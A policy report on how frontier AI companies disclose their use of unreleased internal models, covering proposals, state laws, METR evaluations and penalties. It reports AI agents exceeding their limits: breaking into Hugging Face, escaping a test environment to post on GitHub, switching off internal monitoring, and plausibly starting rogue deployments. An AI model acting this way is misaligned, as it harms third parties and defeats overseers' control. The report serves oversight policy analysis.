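In April 2025, Stix and colleagues proposed requiring a company to finish a system card before using a highly advanced model internally. Selected agencies would receive the card, but the public would not see it. The agencies could then learn about the model before the company used it to write any of its code.

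The card is part of a larger set of precautions. The company would test the model for scheming before internal use and set rules for who may use it and at what level of access. An internal team and an oversight board would supervise the model's use, and the company would prepare emergency plans with the government.

Stix and colleagues address their proposals to companies, so disclosure would be voluntary. They suggest governments could reward openness with access to energy and help with security. That might appeal to a company short of electricity. It would also give the government an interest in the company's success, which is awkward for officials who may later have to raise the alarm.

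A card can also become outdated quickly, since engineers keep retraining internal models. Later proposals therefore ask for repeated reports.

### Fifteen questions for companies

SB 53 and Europe's Code of Practice both require reports that touch on internal use, but neither specifies in detail what a company should disclose about it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes fifteen questions, in four categories, for companies to answer to fill this gap.

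| Category | What the company would report | Main worry about reporting it | Suggested protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and where they are far ahead; scores on tests of AI research and programming; the share of internal computing they use | Competitors could learn about a new training run or the company's research strategy | Tell regulators first and the public after a short delay; publish only general figures |
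| Usage | What tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews | Competitors could copy working methods; the answers could cause bad publicity | Publish a summary and give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | What monitoring and controls are in place; how the company has tried to defeat them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Attackers, or a misaligned model, could learn how to avoid the controls | Remove sensitive details from public versions; send the rest through secure channels |
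| Governance | Which uses are banned; what rules staff follow; how the company responds to worrying behaviour and updates its policies; roughly how many people have access and how senior they are | Weak internal procedures could embarrass the company | Allow confidential reviews |

The question about computing concerns inference, which means running a finished model to get answers. A model often performs better when it uses more computing on a problem, so two companies with equally well-trained models may get very different results. The legal thresholds count only the computing used in training, so they would not capture this difference.

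Charnock and colleagues accept that answering all fifteen questions may be too much at first. They would give priority to four:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- How do internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models in relevant areas?
- What safeguards apply to internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

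The proposed disclosures were chosen partly because companies already collect much of the information or have promised to. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, says its risk reports will cover internal models that may pose risks beyond those of its public models.

The second question is the most useful for the balance of power, because the answer would directly describe what unreleased models can do. A company might say, for example, that its internal model was slightly better at writing but far better at hacking. The question about who has access is not among the four priority questions, although Charnock and colleagues say the answer would help outsiders judge how concentrated control over a model is. A company could therefore answer all four without disclosing that only three executives could use its best model.

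### When to report, and to whom

Charnock and colleagues propose requiring companies to report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. They reason that a fixed schedule is easier to enforce, while reports triggered by changes are more informative but depend on companies to notice and admit them.

The 90-day limit would help with gradual improvement, though a large gain could still go unreported. A company whose model got 1% better at hacking each day could put off reporting for no more than 90 days, but by then the model's score would be about 2.4 times as high (1.01⁹⁰).

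Charnock and colleagues draw on a proposal by Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy to make "significant" less vague. A company would publish a safety case, a reasoned argument that its internal use is safe enough, and report anything that undermined it. A short report could reaffirm the old safety case if little had changed after 90 days, but a big jump in capability would call for a full report. Charnock and colleagues add that companies should report new uses of models on "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data and maintaining core infrastructure, even if the safety case still holds.

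Charnock and colleagues argue that when a model helps build its successor, outsiders need to know how much freedom that model has, whether or not it has been released.

One proposal is for companies to publish a separate periodic report instead of adding a section to system cards, because a system card appears only when a company releases a model and might leave out internal work unrelated to that model. The public would get a general report with sensitive details removed, and regulators and trusted evaluators such as METR would get the rest. For now, each company would decide what belongs in which version, so a cautious company could publish very little.

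### Measuring how much research AI does

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to measure how far AI has taken over a company's research, which a list of a model's tasks doesn't show. The measurements are meant to help determine whether automation speeds up AI capabilities more than safety work, and whether people can still oversee the research as it gets faster. Existing data come mostly from benchmarks. Models can quickly reach the top scores on these, and the scores don't show how much work AI does inside a company.

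In a post about the paper, Chan and colleagues describe 14 metrics in four categories, mainly for companies to track. They include how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems subvert human control, and the share of research spending that goes to computing and equipment instead of people (the capital share).

Suppose a company spends $400 million on computing for research and $600 million on researchers, so the capital share is 40%. Two years later it spends $1.6 billion on computing and $400 million on researchers, and the share is 80%. AI may have taken over many of the researchers' tasks, or the company may be running larger experiments with a smaller staff. Figures on how the remaining researchers spend their time would help distinguish these explanations, which is a good reason to collect several metrics together.

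A company could track all 14 and show them only to its managers. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* therefore recommends that companies publish information on how far they have automated their research, and that Congress legally require them to be transparent about how they manage the risks.

### Quarterly filings to Washington

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, has worked out such a law in more detail. Its August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), takes its timetable from financial regulation. Companies on American stock exchanges file results every quarter and report certain major events within four business days. Under the blueprint, AI companies would report on the automation of their research every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change.

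Companies would mainly report figures an auditor could check, such as the share of computing that goes to autonomous AI work and the share of that work a person has examined. They could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work AI had done, but only as a supplement.

Each filing would also have to say whether human oversight was meaningful. One test is whether reviewers have time to assess what the AI systems produce. If ten people had to split the approval of 5,000 changes to the company's code in an eight-hour day, each would have less than a minute per change. The company could truthfully say that a human reviewed everything, but it would probably fail the test.

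The blueprint would cover companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It has no revenue test, so it would still cover companies that live on investors' money. It still relies on a computing threshold, which is a weakness, though a regulator would have to update the number regularly and eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities. The filings also concern a company's research as a whole, so once one large model brought a company under the law, the research done by its cheaper models would seem to count as well.

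Most of this information would stay with the federal government. The filings would be confidential, and trade secrets in them would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law on public access to government records. The public would see companies' summaries on safety, testing and oversight, and a yearly government report combining data from all the companies.

The blueprint would give officials more power than the researchers' proposals would. Government examiners would test internal models as well as released ones. In an emergency, senior officials could order a company to stop using a model internally, though the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

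The four-day notice covers only changes in how far AI has automated research. If an internal model became much better at hacking but did no more research than before, the company would not have to give notice. Officials would have to learn of the change from their own tests, or from the company if its safety framework required it to notify them.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organisations in a letter that asked Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". In October, it again called for major developers to disclose whether and how extensively they use their own AI to build new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). *Policy proposal would require firms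 to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers at the time.

### Bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would let the Department of Energy obtain a model itself, but officials would first need to know whom to ask. They could learn that from a notice within four business days, like the one in the August blueprint, so the two proposals would work better together.

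Other members of Congress have proposed simpler reporting rules. A House bill from 25 June 2026 would require developers to report their frontier models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced a bill in September that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. How much either bill would reveal about unreleased models depends on whether its requirements apply before release.

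By October, the bills were competing with what *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described as a "plethora of legislative ideas" ahead of the November elections.

### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. It made the proposal about a month after admitting its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in.

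The company defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified, without anyone having to show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Some of OpenAI's other incidents would probably not have qualified. The model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub did not obviously breach another organisation's security. The agents that switched off monitoring inside OpenAI also fall outside the definition, because no other organisation was involved.

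Even the incidents that OpenAI's change covers would become known only after a model had done something wrong, or nearly had. The change would not reveal that a dangerous model existed as long as the model behaved well.

The request drew some suspicion because OpenAI had fought SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. According to The Next Web, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny". But he welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to many policymakers. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested a more cynical reading, in which OpenAI advertises how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then takes credit for slowing them down.

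When a company asks for regulation, people may also suspect that it wants to burden its rivals. OpenAI was already rewriting its safety rules after the break-in, so a legal duty to monitor models in training might cost it little extra, while a smaller developer would have to build a monitoring system from scratch. This is a good reason to examine which companies the rule would bind, but a weak one for rejecting it. If only the companies that had been caught improved their monitoring, the next break-in could easily come from a company that had not improved its own.

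The request reached California in the last days of the legislative session. The Next Web reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time, and that OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor models during training if the changes did not pass.

### Would it cost too much or expose trade secrets?

Charnock and colleagues did not estimate how much money or staff time their reports would take. They expect the first report to take the most, because the company would have to list all its internal models and set up a process. Later reports could reuse material from system cards, safety cases and the quarterly summaries the company must already send to California. Running difficult benchmarks takes a lot of computing and careful work, but leading companies already do it for major releases.

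The reply is convincing for quarterly reports and less so for reports triggered by changes. If engineers made one significant change every two weeks, the company would owe about 26 reports a year instead of four. Charnock and colleagues admit that frequent changes could lead to rushed or inaccurate reports. Short updates for small changes would reduce the work, but someone would still have to decide which kind of report each change required.

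Americans for Responsible Innovation would limit the cost by covering only a handful of rich developers. A company that barely met the blueprint's spending test would spend $100 million a year on training, so even a $2 million reporting team would add only 2% to that budget. The same team could be a serious burden for a small company.

Trade secrets are a harder problem because some of the facts most useful to disclose are also the most valuable to competitors. If a company reveals that its internal model belongs to a new family, competitors learn that it has finished a large training run, perhaps months before they otherwise would. Figures on its computing use could show which lines of research it thinks are promising and make competitors race harder.

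The usual answer is to give the details to fewer people. A company might tell the public that its internal model is "substantially better at programming" and give a regulator the exact scores. Evaluators could sign confidentiality agreements. This is plausible, since tax offices and bank inspectors already handle secrets of similar value. But if only a regulator gets the details, other companies and the public can't use them to protect themselves.

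Fear of embarrassment may be as strong a motive for secrecy as competition. If companies had to publish every weakness they found, they might look less hard for them, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. Confidential reviews would spare a company public criticism, though a regulator could still object to what it read. The August blueprint adds some legal protection. It would punish companies for knowingly false statements, but not merely for making a truthful disclosure or for a mistake they found and corrected in good faith. Outsiders would still need another way to check whether a report is true.

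### One model under each proposal

Suppose a large frontier developer finishes training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and starts using it on 1 March 2027. The developer never intends to release it. Only 40 researchers have access, and the model is far better at hacking than anything the company sells. On 5 May the developer lets the model start training runs without asking anyone. On 20 June the model breaks into another company's server and copies confidential files, but nobody is hurt.

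Under current law, the company would send California, New York and Illinois a quarterly summary of whatever risks it had assessed. The summary would not have to name the model or mention its hacking ability, its 40 users or its new permission. The company might not have to report the break-in, for the same reasons that the Hugging Face incident fell below California's threshold. In Europe, the company could argue that it did not have to give notice of a model it would never sell.

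| Proposal | What it would add | Who would learn it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | The model's capabilities, including hacking, with test results and safeguards | Cleared staff and selected government agencies | Before 1 March |
| Charnock and colleagues | In public, a general statement that internal models are far ahead at hacking; in confidence, details such as who has access and how long the model works alone | The public, regulators and trusted evaluators | Soon after 1 March, and again after 5 May |
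| Chan and colleagues | Changes in research spending and researchers' time, and a count of subversion incidents | Whomever the company chose to tell | Whenever the company chose |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (August blueprint) | How much research AI does by itself, and how much of it people check | A federal regulator; the public would get only a safety summary | Every quarter, and within four business days of discovering that the May change was material |
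| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Code, training data and weights | The Department of Energy | After the department asked |
| OpenAI's changes to SB 53 | The break-in | Probably California's Office of Emergency Services | Probably within 15 days of discovering it |

If the company followed the proposal by Charnock and colleagues, a grid operator could read in March that an internal model had become unusually good at hacking. None of the other proposals would reliably give the operator that warning. The public version of the disclosure might still omit whether the model could attack industrial software.

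If the chief executive and two colleagues kept the model for themselves and used it only to study rival companies and politicians, the company would not have to report it under Charnock and colleagues' proposal, because that use falls outside the proposal's definition of a privileged task. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies are very likely to use their unreleased models for AI research, which would bring those models under the rule. That is probably true of most unreleased models, but a few people who wanted to keep theirs secret could avoid using it for research. Stix and colleagues would still require a system card, because they count any internal use of a highly advanced model, whatever its purpose.

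## Can anyone check what companies report?

In a report published in August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

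If the factor of 1.97 is right, the public sentence was true. But it would also have been true if the factor had been 1.2, so readers could not tell from the sentence which it was.

### A summary and its evidence

The three US state laws require only summaries about companies' internal use of AI models. A summary gives the company's conclusion without the test scores, usage records, staff surveys and assumptions behind it, so officials have to trust that the conclusion follows from that evidence.

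METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automated AI research, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR needed a good deal of private material to check the company's reasoning. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

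METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But the reviewers thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, which matters to anyone who relies on it to know when to start preparing.

Outsiders can test a released model. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October the research group Epoch AI placed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra joint first on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1. Outsiders can run such tests on an unreleased model only if the company gives them access or the law requires it to.

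### Audits of procedure

From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. According to METR's guide to the frontier AI laws, the auditor must understand frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee must not depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably needed for the audit, though it can require the auditor to read it on the premises, make no copies and sign a confidentiality agreement.

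The auditor checks whether the company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. Suppose a company commits in its framework to running a sabotage test before any model may edit research code. An auditor could confirm that the company ran the test and that the safety committee read the results. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether the test was adequate or whether the committee was right to be reassured.

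This is still useful, because it would expose a company that never ran the test. The audit covers compliance with "this Section" of the Illinois Act, which includes the confidential internal-use summaries as well as the framework. An auditor should therefore be able to check whether the company sent its summaries, and perhaps whether they match the assessments in its files.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials may ask to see the full text, which the company must keep for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. That retention rule fits poorly with models that customers never use. Audits are also yearly, so a company could build, use and replace several internal models between them.

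### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator with access to a model can directly test the company's claims about it. METR did this in early 2026 for its first Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models.

The companies agreed to this voluntarily. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public report on all four, according to its lawyers, Neal & Leroy. METR's researchers could read the models' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. According to METR's posts, collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

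METR ran six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks. It found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but only when progress was easy to check. They did much worse at strategic judgement and at anticipating an opponent.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR said its access had let it set this limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

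Other parts of the assessment depended on what the companies told METR. Its record of agents misbehaving included incidents that companies had reported privately, and it could not count incidents that a company had missed or kept to itself. METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, but a lack of known cases is weaker evidence than a test result.

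The assessment also did not examine whether executives could use an obedient model to overpower everyone else, which is the danger that matters most to a balance of power. METR studied harm that AI agents might cause on their own initiative. Someone with the same access could investigate misuse by executives, for instance by checking who can change a model's instructions and whether anyone reviews what senior staff ask it to do.

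Such findings also go out of date quickly. METR published the report on 19 May, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than two months later. METR argues that periodically assessing whole companies is more promising than the usual practice of assessing a single model when it goes on sale.

Europe's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. According to METR's guide, signatories should engage independent evaluators for each new frontier model, and at least every six months after that for their most capable ones. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. A signatory can skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. It could also argue that the EU AI Act does not cover a model it never sells.

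### Twice as fast, but on what evidence?

METR looked more closely at Anthropic that autumn, investigating from 12 August to 29 October how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held around 15 interviews and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team worked from the company's records and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

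Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main benchmark estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave anything from 1.1 times, which is almost no change, to 2.9 times.

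Readers would need the rest of the evidence to choose between these, and most of it is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

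The public therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, since METR doesn't profit when Anthropic looks safe. But METR depends on the companies' goodwill, because any of them could refuse it access in the future. METR's website states that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and free use of their models. In October, Anthropic went further and gave METR's researchers the same level of access to internal systems as its own employees, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

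### Three reports that cannot rank the companies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published accounts of their internal progress in late 2026, though no law required them to. Comparing these accounts may not show which company is ahead.

| Company | What it measured | Result | What limits the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (November) | Share of research tasks of two to four hours that agents finished unaided | 46% | Depends on which tasks the staff gave to agents |
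| Google DeepMind (October) | Share of code changes that needed a person to steer or contribute | About 88% | A change can be one line or a whole program |
| Anthropic (December) | Capability scores of internal and released models | A November internal model scored well above Fable 5.2 | Outsiders cannot run the internal model |

The OpenAI figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) highlights how uneven the results were. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at about three quarters of the complex coding tasks for inference. A company whose staff mostly gave agents training runs to watch would report a much higher average than one whose staff mostly gave them inference code, even if both used the same model.

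Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that 88% of Google's code changes needed a person, which means 12% did not. Comparing that 12% with OpenAI's 46% doesn't show that OpenAI had automated its research almost four times as far, because one figure counts code changes and the other counts research tasks. A single company's agents could finish 46% of its research tasks alone while its engineers still had a hand in 88% of changes to its main code.

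Each company also uses its own capability index. OpenAI and Anthropic each maintain a version of Epoch's index, and Google DeepMind has an internal one. Even if the scales matched, each company would be comparing its speed with its own past. Suppose company A used to gain 5 points a year and now gains 10, while company B has gained 12 every year. A can truthfully report that its speed has doubled, and B that it has not accelerated, even though B is still improving faster. The choice of baseline may have affected METR's estimate too, because Anthropic progressed relatively slowly before late 2025. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4.

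A company can also choose which of its own numbers to report. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it doesn't measure how quickly the models improve. OpenAI similarly warned in an earlier report, from September, that although its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, overall progress probably would not keep pace with those figures.

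In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true, since AI might contribute a lot to progress that would otherwise have slowed down, but outsiders don't have the data to check.

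A fair ranking would need one evaluator to run the same tests on every company's best internal model at about the same time. METR's four-company assessment suggests this is feasible, at least while the companies agree to it.

### Estimates from chips and data centres

Outsiders can do some checking without anyone's permission. Data centres are hard to hide, and analysts can use their power supply and chips to estimate a company's computing capacity. If a company told a regulator that it had trained no large models, but a new site capable of a huge training run had been drawing full power for months, the regulator would have good reason to ask questions.

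But a site's capacity sets only an upper limit on the training done there. A site that can perform 10^27 operations in three months could use them all to train one model, train ten models at the states' threshold of 10^26, or only answer customers' questions. Estimates for individual models can also be far off, as Vladimir Nesov's apparently were for several Claude models.

Someone watching only Anthropic's data centres would probably have missed the company's acceleration. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation, and guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October.

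### What employees may report

Employees can see things inside a company that satellites cannot. California's SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage risk when they report concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities, a supervisor or a colleague responsible for the matter. They must have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. All other employees based in California are also protected if they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, which could include a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The company must also give its risk staff a way to raise concerns anonymously.

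Illinois may protect whistleblowers more broadly. According to METR's guide, its amended Whistleblower Act protects good-faith disclosure of violations without listing who may receive it, so the law might cover an employee who went to a newspaper. In the EU, employees can report to the AI Office through an online tool.

These rules protect someone who knows that a report is false. An engineer who uses an unreleased model every day may never see the confidential summary the company sent to the state, and so may not realise that it left the model out. Contractors may know just as much, but the Legislature removed them from the bill's protections, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Employees also have a weaker case if they are worried about an abuse of power, because the legal definition of catastrophic risk barely covers one. And if only the chief executive and two loyal colleagues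 use a model, there may be no potential whistleblower.

### False statements and the Midas complaint

SB 53 bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Without this exception, companies might disclose as little as possible for fear that an honest mistake would put them in court. But the exception also protects most overly optimistic summaries, though not lies. If a regulator challenged Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2", for example, the company could point to a central estimate that was below two.

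It is easier to show that a company has broken its own rules. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to comply with the law, promising to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to give it a tier from one to three for each.

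OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and published no tiers for any of them. It evaluated the models under a different document, its Preparedness Framework, which according to Midas does not include loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

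Midas has a strong case that the documents don't match. OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately, so the mismatch doesn't prove that it skipped the assessments. But SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model, so unpublished tiers would still be hard to defend.

A company that writes its own safety rules also gets the first chance to interpret them, as an earlier dispute showed. In February, Midas alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own rules required for a model with high cyber risk. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only when that risk was combined with long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked, according to Fortune (2026). The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny any investigation.

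Midas could make both accusations because OpenAI had released the models and published their system cards. Anyone with internet access could have compared the cards with the company's promises, as Midas did. An unreleased model has no public card, so a similar broken promise would probably go unnoticed.

### Ten minutes of revenue

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, after the Legislature cut it from $10 million. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. If a court upheld all three of Midas's allegations and imposed the maximum each time, the penalties would equal about half an hour's revenue. Illinois can fine a developer $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement or for submitting false information. A full year of those fines would equal less than four minutes of the same company's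 revenue.

Suppose the company could gain $100 million by leaving a model out of its reports, perhaps because rivals would take longer to notice a new line of research. If it sees a 20% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty for one violation is 0.2 × $1 million, or $200,000. The expected fines would match the gain only if the state could prove 500 separate violations after catching the company.

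Europe's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue. At the same 20% chance, the expected cost is $300 million, enough to deter the company if it believes the AI Act covers the model.

In the United States, deterrence has to come mostly from reputation and litigation. A lawsuit can lead to court-ordered changes and force a company to hand over records, as California is attempting with OpenAI. If exposure cost the company 1% of a year's revenue in lost customers, that would be $500 million, and a 20% chance of losing it would just offset the $100 million gain. If the chance of getting caught were 2%, exposure would have to cost 10% of a year's revenue to have the same effect. Larger fines would help, but they can't make up for a very small chance of detection.

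### The case for "trust but verify"

California chose this arrangement deliberately. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, GovAI and other institutions, defends it as a way to learn. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned before SB 53 passed.

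Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 lacks verification. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls the law a first step towards transparency and quotes Newsom's own verdict that it "does a little, not enough".

For unreleased models, the objection is correct under current law. California receives summaries without the evidence, has no audit requirement and depends on companies to invite evaluators in. Defenders of "trust but verify" concede part of this, since they want the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Their argument for starting with disclosure is still reasonable, because a state that had never seen a company's risk assessments would struggle to write good rules for auditing them, but it weakens with each year that passes without such checks.

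The state will also have to find people who can check the reports. By the time *Trust but Verify* came out, one of its writers had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' summaries. Another had joined Anthropic, and a member of the paper's advisory group had joined OpenAI.

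## Do the reports reach others in time, and can they act on them?

An accurate report on an unreleased model helps only people who read it early enough to act on it. Under the state laws, the earliest reports go to the fewest people.

### Who may read the summaries

California's SB 53, as published in the legal database Counsel Stack, limits internal-use summaries to readers with a "specific need to know". Illinois uses the same test, which its General Assembly extended to the state's attorney general as well as its emergency agency. New York's test is a little looser. Section 1422, in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), requires readers to be "authorized to know", so the office could probably show a summary to an outside specialist whose advice would be useful but not essential.

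Illinois, like California, exempts the summaries from public-records requests. New York's legislators evidently meant to do the same, but their exemption refers to reports on internal use under section 1421, while the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A newspaper that argued the exemption therefore doesn't cover the summaries would probably lose, because section 1421 requires no confidential report that the exemption could refer to instead, and New York's records law separately protects trade secrets.

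The three laws differ more in what officials may pass on.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| May officials send internal-use summaries to others? | The law does not say | Yes, to "other governmental entities" | The law does not say |
| Who else may receive incident reports? | The Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies | Other governmental entities | The General Assembly, the governor, the federal government and state agencies |
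| First yearly report to lawmakers | From 1 January 2027, on incidents only | From 1 January 2028, on incidents and anything else relevant to frontier model safety | By 1 January 2029, with the same scope as New York's |

The California and Illinois laws don't say whether officials may share the summaries, but that omission is not quite a ban. An official could argue that a cybersecurity expert at another agency has a "need to know". The company's lawyers could reply that the legislature listed the reports officials may share and left the summaries out. A cautious official would probably not share a summary outside the office.

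New York's office can share a summary with "governmental entities" at its discretion. It may weigh the severity of an incident, continuing risks and the need to coordinate, and it must consider sending the summary to the attorney general. The Act does not define that term, which could include another state, a federal agency or a city-owned electric utility. It would not include a private utility running the same software, so a grid operator's chance of seeing a warning could depend on whether the grid is publicly owned.

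The yearly reports will come too late to help anyone who has to repair software, and officials must remove anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. New York and Illinois could still use them to describe a trend, such as several companies reporting that their internal models are much better at hacking than their products. California's report covers only incidents that the emergency office has reviewed, and the office decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not have to be reported.

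Officials could also write their own warning. The access rules, which protect the companies' reports, do not expressly forbid an emergency agency from advising every utility to check its industrial software by June. But utilities receive a lot of security advice, and many would put this check behind other work if the agency could not explain why it was urgent.

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending the reports to other states over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York is well placed to do this because its AI office belongs to the Department of Financial Services. The plan would help states without their own reporting law, and officials in several states could compare what the same company had told each of them.

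New York can exempt a document from its own public-records law but not from another state's, so each state receiving documents through the platform would need an exemption or a binding promise of confidentiality. The platform would connect only governments, so a state that received a summary would still have to decide what it could tell a private utility.

### The unpublished White House framework

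A separate federal arrangement could give outsiders access to an unreleased model itself. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. According to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, agencies had to design a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Those partners then get early access, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, as BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14.

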